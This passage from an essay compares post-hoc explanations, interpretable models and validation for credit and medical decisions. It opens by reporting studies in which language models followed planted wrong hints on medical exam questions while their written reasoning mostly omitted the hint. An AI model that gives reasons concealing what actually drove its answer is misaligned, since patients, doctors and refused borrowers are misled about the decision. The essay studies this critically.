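The results were worse with medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. The models scored between 86 and 92 per cent. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases, but followed it about as often as the others.

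A hint this blunt is close to an instruction, and these models are trained to follow instructions, so it is not very surprising that they followed it so often. It is more worrying that their written reasons didn't mention the hint. A patient's record may contain another doctor's mistaken guess, and a language model could repeat that guess with a page of medical reasoning that makes it look like an independent opinion.

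*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right in one sense, because an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the factors it includes. But such an explanation is little help to a refused borrower, since it may leave out the main factor, and US lenders are not allowed to omit a principal reason.

### Removing the stated reasons

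In the opposite test, researchers delete a fact that the model cited in its reasons and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the fact may not have affected it. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 per cent of the time. When Afolabi and colleagues deleted the text behind one reasoning step at a time, the answer changed about 10 per cent of the time.

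These low figures partly reflect a flaw in the test. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk is 15 per cent or more. The applicant with a late payment and high debt would have a risk of 20 per cent without the late payment and 30 per cent without the debt, so the lender would still refuse her if only one were removed. The test would count both reasons as irrelevant to the decision, even though removing both would lower her risk to 10 per cent and get her the loan. Medical cases often contain such overlapping evidence.

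The flaw may also explain why, in the study by Bolla and colleagues, deleting a cited concept changed 39.8 per cent of wrong answers but only 21.2 per cent of right ones. They suspect that the models reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons, but the test can't distinguish this from another explanation. A model that is unsure will change its answer after almost any edit, and a model with plenty of evidence for the right answer can lose one piece of it without changing its answer.

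How often a model needs its written steps to reach its answer depends on the type of model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that the written steps of most general-purpose models were necessary less than 18 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical exam questions. Perhaps a model needs every step to get a sum right, but can still reach a diagnosis without one by using the remaining evidence or what it has memorised.

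With images, a researcher can replace the whole image and check whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If a system correctly answers that an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, its answer should change when the researcher substitutes an X-ray that shows none. Four systems kept about half of their correct answers after such a swap, and another answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Two systems that received the images scored lower than a medical language model that received only the questions. A description of a shadow in the lower right lung can't explain an answer that would have been the same without the shadow. *CheXthought* (2026) includes a simpler test, which asks for a step-by-step reading of an X-ray without supplying one, so any disease in the reply is invented.

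### Checking the file and checking the model

Written reasons mix claims about the applicant, such as that she missed a payment, with claims about the model, such as that the missed payment is the main reason for her score. A loan officer can look up the missed payment, but to check the claim about the model, someone has to change the payment record in the model's input and run the model again.

A model's written claims about a patient can help a doctor even if they misreport how the model reached its diagnosis. If the text mentions a low sodium level she had overlooked, she can confirm it in the laboratory results and reconsider. She should then ask whether the finding supports the diagnosis in this patient. Some of CORA's users seem to have gone wrong at this step.

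A lender can't verify an explanation by checking its facts alone. An officer could have confirmed the borrower's age, income and plans in the venture loan narrative against the file, and the explanation would still have been wrong. If a separate credit model produced the score, the lender can compare the narrative with the attributions and test the attributions on the model.

If a language model made the decision, the lender would need to test the language model itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does this for financial predictions by asking a language model whether each feature should have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then comparing the replies with SHAP values computed from its actual predictions. Computing those values takes many runs of a large model, which is expensive. A US lender would still need a similar test for each refusal, because the notice must give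 the factors that the lender actually used, and the language model's own account is not good evidence of them.

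## Would a simpler model or thorough testing serve better than an explanation?

If people can read a lender's model, they don't need a separate method to find out why the lender refused someone. Some researchers therefore want lenders and hospitals to replace complex models with readable ones. Others would keep the complex models and focus on showing that they work.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

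Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, since one that always matched the black box could replace it.
2. People can't rely on explanations in a high-stakes decision if a tenth of them are wrong and nobody knows which.
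3. An interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation, so the two can't disagree.
4. If the data consist of meaningful features, such as income and payment history, an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box.
5. Lenders, hospitals and courts should therefore use interpretable models for decisions that matter.

The claim that every explanation is wrong somewhere fits LIME, which imitates the model with a simpler formula. It fits SHAP and counterfactuals less well, because they aren't meant to imitate the model. Exact SHAP values can be correct for every applicant and still leave out most of what the model does. Rudin objects to this separately, arguing that explanations are often too incomplete to be useful. In her example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

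She also has practical objections. A loan officer may know something that isn't in the file, such as a job offer, and with a points score the officer can at least see that the model hasn't already counted it. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs over 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

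The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved predictions more than changing the algorithm did. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this advantage of readable models.

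### How a readable model gives its reasons

The loan model used throughout, 10 + 20L + 10D + 15LD, is interpretable because anyone can read each feature's effect from the formula. Larger additive models, such as the pneumonia model that doctors could edit, also sum separate terms for features and pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular version from Microsoft Research, the explainable boosting machine. This model's explanation of a single prediction is exact because it consists of the numbers the model adds up.

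A points score is an additive model with a few whole-number points. Doctors have written many by hand, and Rudin describes an algorithm that learns them from data by minimising

prediction error + λ × (number of features used)

with every point value a whole number from −10 to 10. A larger λ gives a shorter score that may be less accurate. The search is much harder than ordinary training, but for a moderate number of features it takes only minutes.

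Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a larger model of this kind, with Rudin on the team. These are its points for one feature, a risk estimate from outside the lender on which a higher number is better:

| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
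| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The training ensures that the points can only fall as the estimate rises, so a better estimate can never count against an applicant. The model sorts its 23 features into ten groups, calculates a risk of default from each group, and combines the ten risks using fixed weights.

Its reasons for a prediction are the two conditions that counted most in each of the two groups that contributed most. For one applicant with a 95.2 per cent risk, the groups were delinquency (1.973 points) and the age of her accounts (1.947 points). The four reasons were her worst delinquency in the past year, a share of accounts never delinquent of 95 per cent or less, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The fourth reason adds nothing to the third, because anyone who meets the 48-month condition also meets the 69-month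 one.

These reasons come straight from the calculation, but as with SHAP, their order still depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. This ranking involves no comparison and is based on each group's whole contribution, including any part an accepted applicant would also have received.

Some additive models are also hard to read in practice. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the terms for pairs of features often have such irregular shapes that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike restricts each of these terms to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

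### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO held a public competition to explain a credit model. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data, which covered 10,459 homeowners who had asked for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the instructions were to build a black box and then explain it.

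The winning entry, from IBM, consisted of two rules with three conditions each (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, *AI Explainability 360*, 2021). *TED* (2018) gives one of them, which predicts that an applicant will repay if she has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and balances of no more than 63 per cent of her revolving credit. The rules were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind.

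Chen and colleagues won a separate award from FICO for their additive model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later compared that model with many others on the same data. AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk.

| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
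| Additive model without groups | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Rules, by the method IBM used | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost on the original features | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |

The additive models were at least as accurate as the best black boxes, but their lead is too small to matter because accuracy varied by about 2 points between test samples. Except in the last row, the black boxes in the table also used features the researchers had converted into yes-or-no conditions such as "estimate under 64". That conversion improved XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, much more than any difference between XGBoost and the additive models.

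The rules did badly on AUC, presumably because they only sort applicants into two groups and can't rank people within a group. A lender that sets interest rates by risk could hardly use them.

The prize is weak evidence that rules make good explanations, because nobody asked whether a refused homeowner could use them. Arya and colleagues understand that FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict, with 70 per cent of the score for accuracy and 30 per cent for speed. Two short rules have an obvious advantage in that test. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) interprets the task as predicting the test cases and argues that an accurate but unreadable algorithm could do it.

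A readable model can also depend on an unreadable input. The external risk estimate summarizes other risk markers, and both the winning rule and the additive model use it without showing how it was calculated. A homeowner who learns that her estimate was under 64 knows only that one score was low because another was. US law doesn't accept "your score was too low" as a reason, so the lender might still need an explanation from whoever produced the estimate.

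### Newer comparisons on tables of data

Other credit data are less favourable to simple models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which models that combine many others consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points. With a gain of 4 points, a model would correctly rank about four more of every 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. Over many loans that is worth a lot of money, and it also benefits creditworthy applicants whom the weaker model would have refused.

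The strongest black boxes have also changed. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 credit default datasets. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, large networks pretrained on many other tables, performed best on average. A lender gives such a network its records of past borrowers and new applicants together and gets predictions without further training. The gains were largest when there were few records or few defaults. These networks have no short formula that a person could read, but the paper also cites several studies in which models built to be readable lost little or no accuracy.

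The type of readable model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a single decision tree 0.448, while the paper's own readable network scored 0.634, close to XGBoost's 0.638. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would perform best.

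A lender therefore has to try several readable models on its own records before concluding that they are less accurate than complex ones. The same goes for hospitals that work from patient records. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use.

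### Many good models, many reasons

Rudin offers an explanation of why accurate readable models are so common. Take all the models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Rudin calls the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data the Rashomon set. There are often too few records to tell these models apart, so the set may be large and varied. If it is, it probably contains at least one simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it gives a lender reason to look for a readable model but no guarantee of finding one.

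The same fact makes it harder to speak of a single reason for a refusal. Suppose again that 80 of a lender's 100 past applicants had neither a late payment nor high debt, and 10 per cent of them defaulted. The other 20 had both, and 55 per cent of them defaulted. The lender refuses anyone with a default risk of 35 per cent or more. These three models fit the records equally well.

| Model | Applicant with both | Reason for her refusal | Applicant with high debt only |
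|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 45L | 55, refuse | Late payment | 10, accept |
| 10 + 45D | 55, refuse | High debt | 55, refuse |
| 10 + 22.5L + 22.5D | 55, refuse | Both equally | 32.5, accept |

All three models are readable, and the reason read from each is perfectly faithful to that model. The lender's notice would be accurate whichever model the lender used, because the law requires the notice to state the factors the lender actually considered. But the records don't show whether the late payment or the debt makes her a risk. The lender settled that question by picking a model, and its choice also decides whether the next applicant, who has only high debt, gets a loan.

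Accurate black boxes can also disagree about how much a feature matters. In Li's simulation of credit scores, the average SHAP value for length of credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across five accurate models; the true figure was 31.25. Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This works if the experts know things that the records don't show, but a lender could instead choose the model whose reasons are easiest to defend.

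### Images

Points scores don't work for X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) distinguishes strong interpretability, where the model is as simple as a regression or a small decision tree, from moderate interpretability, where a deep network includes some readable parts. He thinks simple models are unlikely to match a deep network that does very well at a clinical task, and he defends moderate interpretability, with some conditions.

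His main example is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues. Radiologists marked the edges of growths on some of the training images, and the network learned to compare parts of a new image with typical edges. It shows the doctor which part it compared with which example. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it isn't clear how well an unrestricted network would have done, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making this one readable. Rudin reports that similar networks for ordinary photographs were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on.

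Grote has two replies to the worry about accuracy. First, he argues that many record-breaking medical models owe part of their lead to quirks of the test data and do worse elsewhere, so a restricted model with a lower test score might do as well or better in a real hospital. Second, he would prefer a somewhat less accurate model that works consistently across hospitals to one that does very well in some and fails badly in others. He accepts that the first reply is empirical and that better black-box models could refute it.

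He also doubts that there is a sharp line between readable networks and post-hoc explanations. Barnett's network has a component in its last layers that highlights regions of the image, and he asks whether it matters that this component is inside the network instead of on top. It does to some extent, because the prediction has to pass through a built-in component. But a doctor who sees that the network rates two edges as similar still doesn't know what that similarity is based on. The prototypes in the pregnancy-dating study were of this kind, and they brought no clear improvement. The apartment-price experiments also showed that people can miss errors even when a model is readable.

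### Evidence that the model works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should treat medical models the same way. As Grote summarises the argument, medicine and machine learning both produce interventions that work before anyone understands why. Explanations based on incomplete knowledge often mislead, especially when a model has learned only associations. Hospitals should therefore judge a model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomised trial that measures whether patients do better.

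Boris Babic and colleagues also argued in 2021 that a post-hoc explanation comes from a different function than the one that made the prediction, so a doctor who reads it may believe she understands the model when she doesn't. According to Grote, they advise being wary of such explanations and concentrating on whether the model is safe and effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi argued for validation over explanation the same year, and she also co-wrote the position paper by Afroogh and colleagues. They want qualified experts to test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about how the model works inside.

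The comparison with drugs is helpful because it draws attention to patients' health, which hardly any study of explanations has measured. But Grote notes that a drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the labels or the patients differ. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. So one good trial is not enough, and each hospital has to test the model on its own patients and keep testing it.

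Validation is harder for lenders than for hospitals. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had pneumonia, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures come almost entirely from people it accepted. Credit researchers call this the reject inference problem. Unless the lender makes some loans to people it would normally refuse, it has the least evidence about the applicants who are likely to complain.

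### What an average cannot tell one person

Suppose a model is right about 92 per cent of 980 applicants with ordinary credit records, but only half of 20 applicants who recently moved to the country. Its overall accuracy is still 91 per cent, so that figure alone wouldn't reveal the problem with the newcomers. Testing each group separately would, but it can't measure how accurate the model is for one person. Grote compares this with drug trials, which show the average benefit of a treatment but not what it will do for a particular patient.

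An average also gives a refused applicant nothing to dispute. Leonelli calls a decision contestable if the person affected can examine the reasoning and challenge a specific point in it. A points score allows this, since an applicant can say that a late payment was the bank's mistake or that 20 points is too many for it. Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. That claim is too strong if the explanation leads the applicant to a wrong input, because the lender can correct it and run the model again. The applicant would find it much harder to challenge the weight the model gave to a correct input.

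Leonelli also thinks that language models have left many fields without the choice Rudin describes, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. The choice remains open in consumer lending, since the records are tables of named features.

Patients' interests are somewhat different. Among the patients Ploug and Holm describe, one suspects a mistake and another is surprised by her diagnosis. Validation can help the first, but an accuracy figure won't explain the diagnosis to the second. Grote thinks interpreting charts of a model's output is too much to ask of patients. He would have them learn how the system works in general from the doctor or a consent form. That may be enough for many patients, because they can contest a diagnosis with a second opinion or another test. A refused borrower can't take a test to prove she would have repaid, so she depends more on the lender's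 reasons.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A model can also come with a warning that a case is unusual. One way to produce this is to compare several equally good models. The three loan models above agree about everyone in the lender's records, but they put the risk for an applicant with high debt and no late payments at 10, 55 and 32.5 per cent. The disagreement shows that the records aren't enough to determine her risk, so the lender can pass her case to a loan officer.

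Referring uncertain cases to a person helps only if the person does better on them than the model. In a hypothetical example, a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. It is right on 760 of the 800 where it is confident and on 140 of the other 200. If doctors read those 200 instead and get 170 right, the total rises to 930, and doctors have read only a fifth of the X-rays. But X-rays that are hard for the model may be hard for doctors too. If the doctors get only 130 right, the total falls to 890.

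Warnings of this kind also miss mistakes made with high confidence. A network that identifies the hospital from a metal marker may assign a high probability to its diagnosis, and other networks trained on the same films may produce the same diagnosis.

The table compares the options by purpose.

| Purpose | Post-hoc explanation | Interpretable model | Validation | Uncertainty estimate and referral |
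|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons for a refusal | Possible, if the lender checks them on the model | Reasons come from the calculation | No reasons | The officer must add her own reasons |
| Contesting a decision | Can expose a wrong input | Exposes inputs and their weights | Shows only how groups fare | A person can hear the case |
| Deciding whether to adopt a model | Weak evidence | Experts can spot implausible rules | Strongest evidence | Shows how much work is left for people |
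| Deciding whether to follow one prediction | Helps if quick to check | Helps if quick to check | Gives the average for similar cases | Flags doubtful cases, misses confident errors |
| Finding faults | Suggests what to test | Faults are easier to see if the inputs are readable | Finds faults that lower accuracy on new data | Finds cases unlike the training data |

A lender can combine these, for instance by validating a points score and referring borderline applicants to an officer. When the data is a table of named features, I see little reason to start with a black box, but how much accuracy a lender loses by using a simpler model depends on its own data.

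Rudin has proposed two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But an organisation could still try a few poor interpretable models and report that they failed, so the regulator would need access to the data to check.
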